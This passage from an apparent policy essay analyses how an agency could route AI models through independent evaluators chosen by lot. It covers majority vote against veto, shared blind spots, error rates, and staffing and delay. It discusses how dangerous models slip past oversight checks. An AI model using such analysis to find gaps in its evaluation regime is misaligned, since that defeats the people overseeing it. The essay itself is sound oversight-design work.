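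A majority vote has a worse problem when only some evaluators share the blind spot. Suppose Ash and Birch both miss a hazard that Cedar's different method can detect. If the lot picks Ash and Birch, they approve the model and Cedar never sees it. If it picks Cedar and one of the others, they disagree, and the third evaluator misses the hazard too, so the model is approved two to one. A veto would have let Cedar stop the model.

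The agency can keep most of that protection without the veto by making two changes. It could draw the first two evaluators from groups that use different methods, for example one that tests a model's behaviour and one that examines its training. It could also have the third evaluator examine the evidence for the refusal instead of running its usual tests. If Cedar can show the model doing something dangerous, Birch only has to recognise the danger, even if it couldn't have found it itself.

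Suppose the hazard that Ash and Birch miss is present in 2% of dangerous models, and Cedar independently misses 10% of every kind of dangerous model. A simple majority of the three approves 4.1% of dangerous models. If the first pair always includes Cedar, and the third evaluator judges the evidence correctly 90% of the time, the rate falls back to 2.8%. This result requires the refusing evaluator to demonstrate the danger. An evaluator with only a strong suspicion could lose the vote even when it was right.

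### When there are too few evaluators

Choosing evaluators by lot requires a long enough list. If each evaluator is unavailable a fifth of the time, because it is busy or has a conflict of interest, at least three will be available 51% of the time from a list of three, 82% from a list of four, and 98% from a list of six.

The evaluators also need enough staff. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two years of one person's work. If developers submitted 24 models a year and each review took that much effort, the design would need about 52 reviews and 105 full-time evaluators, more than twice METR's full-time staff. Shorter reviews would need fewer people but would probably miss more problems.

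The design would increase staffing more than it would increase delay. If reviews take six weeks on average and vary as in the earlier example, a decision would take about ten weeks, compared with six for one evaluator and eleven for three working at once.

Until there are more evaluators, the agency could use the full design only where a mistake would be hard to reverse. If that applied to 6 of the 24 models and the other 18 each went to one evaluator chosen at random, the number of full-time evaluators needed would fall from 105 to about 62. A single evaluator would wrongly approve 10% of the dangerous models among those 18, so the agency would need to be able to halt any of the 18 quickly. A government institute could also act as the third evaluator when nobody else was free, but if it settled every disagreement, its blind spots would affect every developer.
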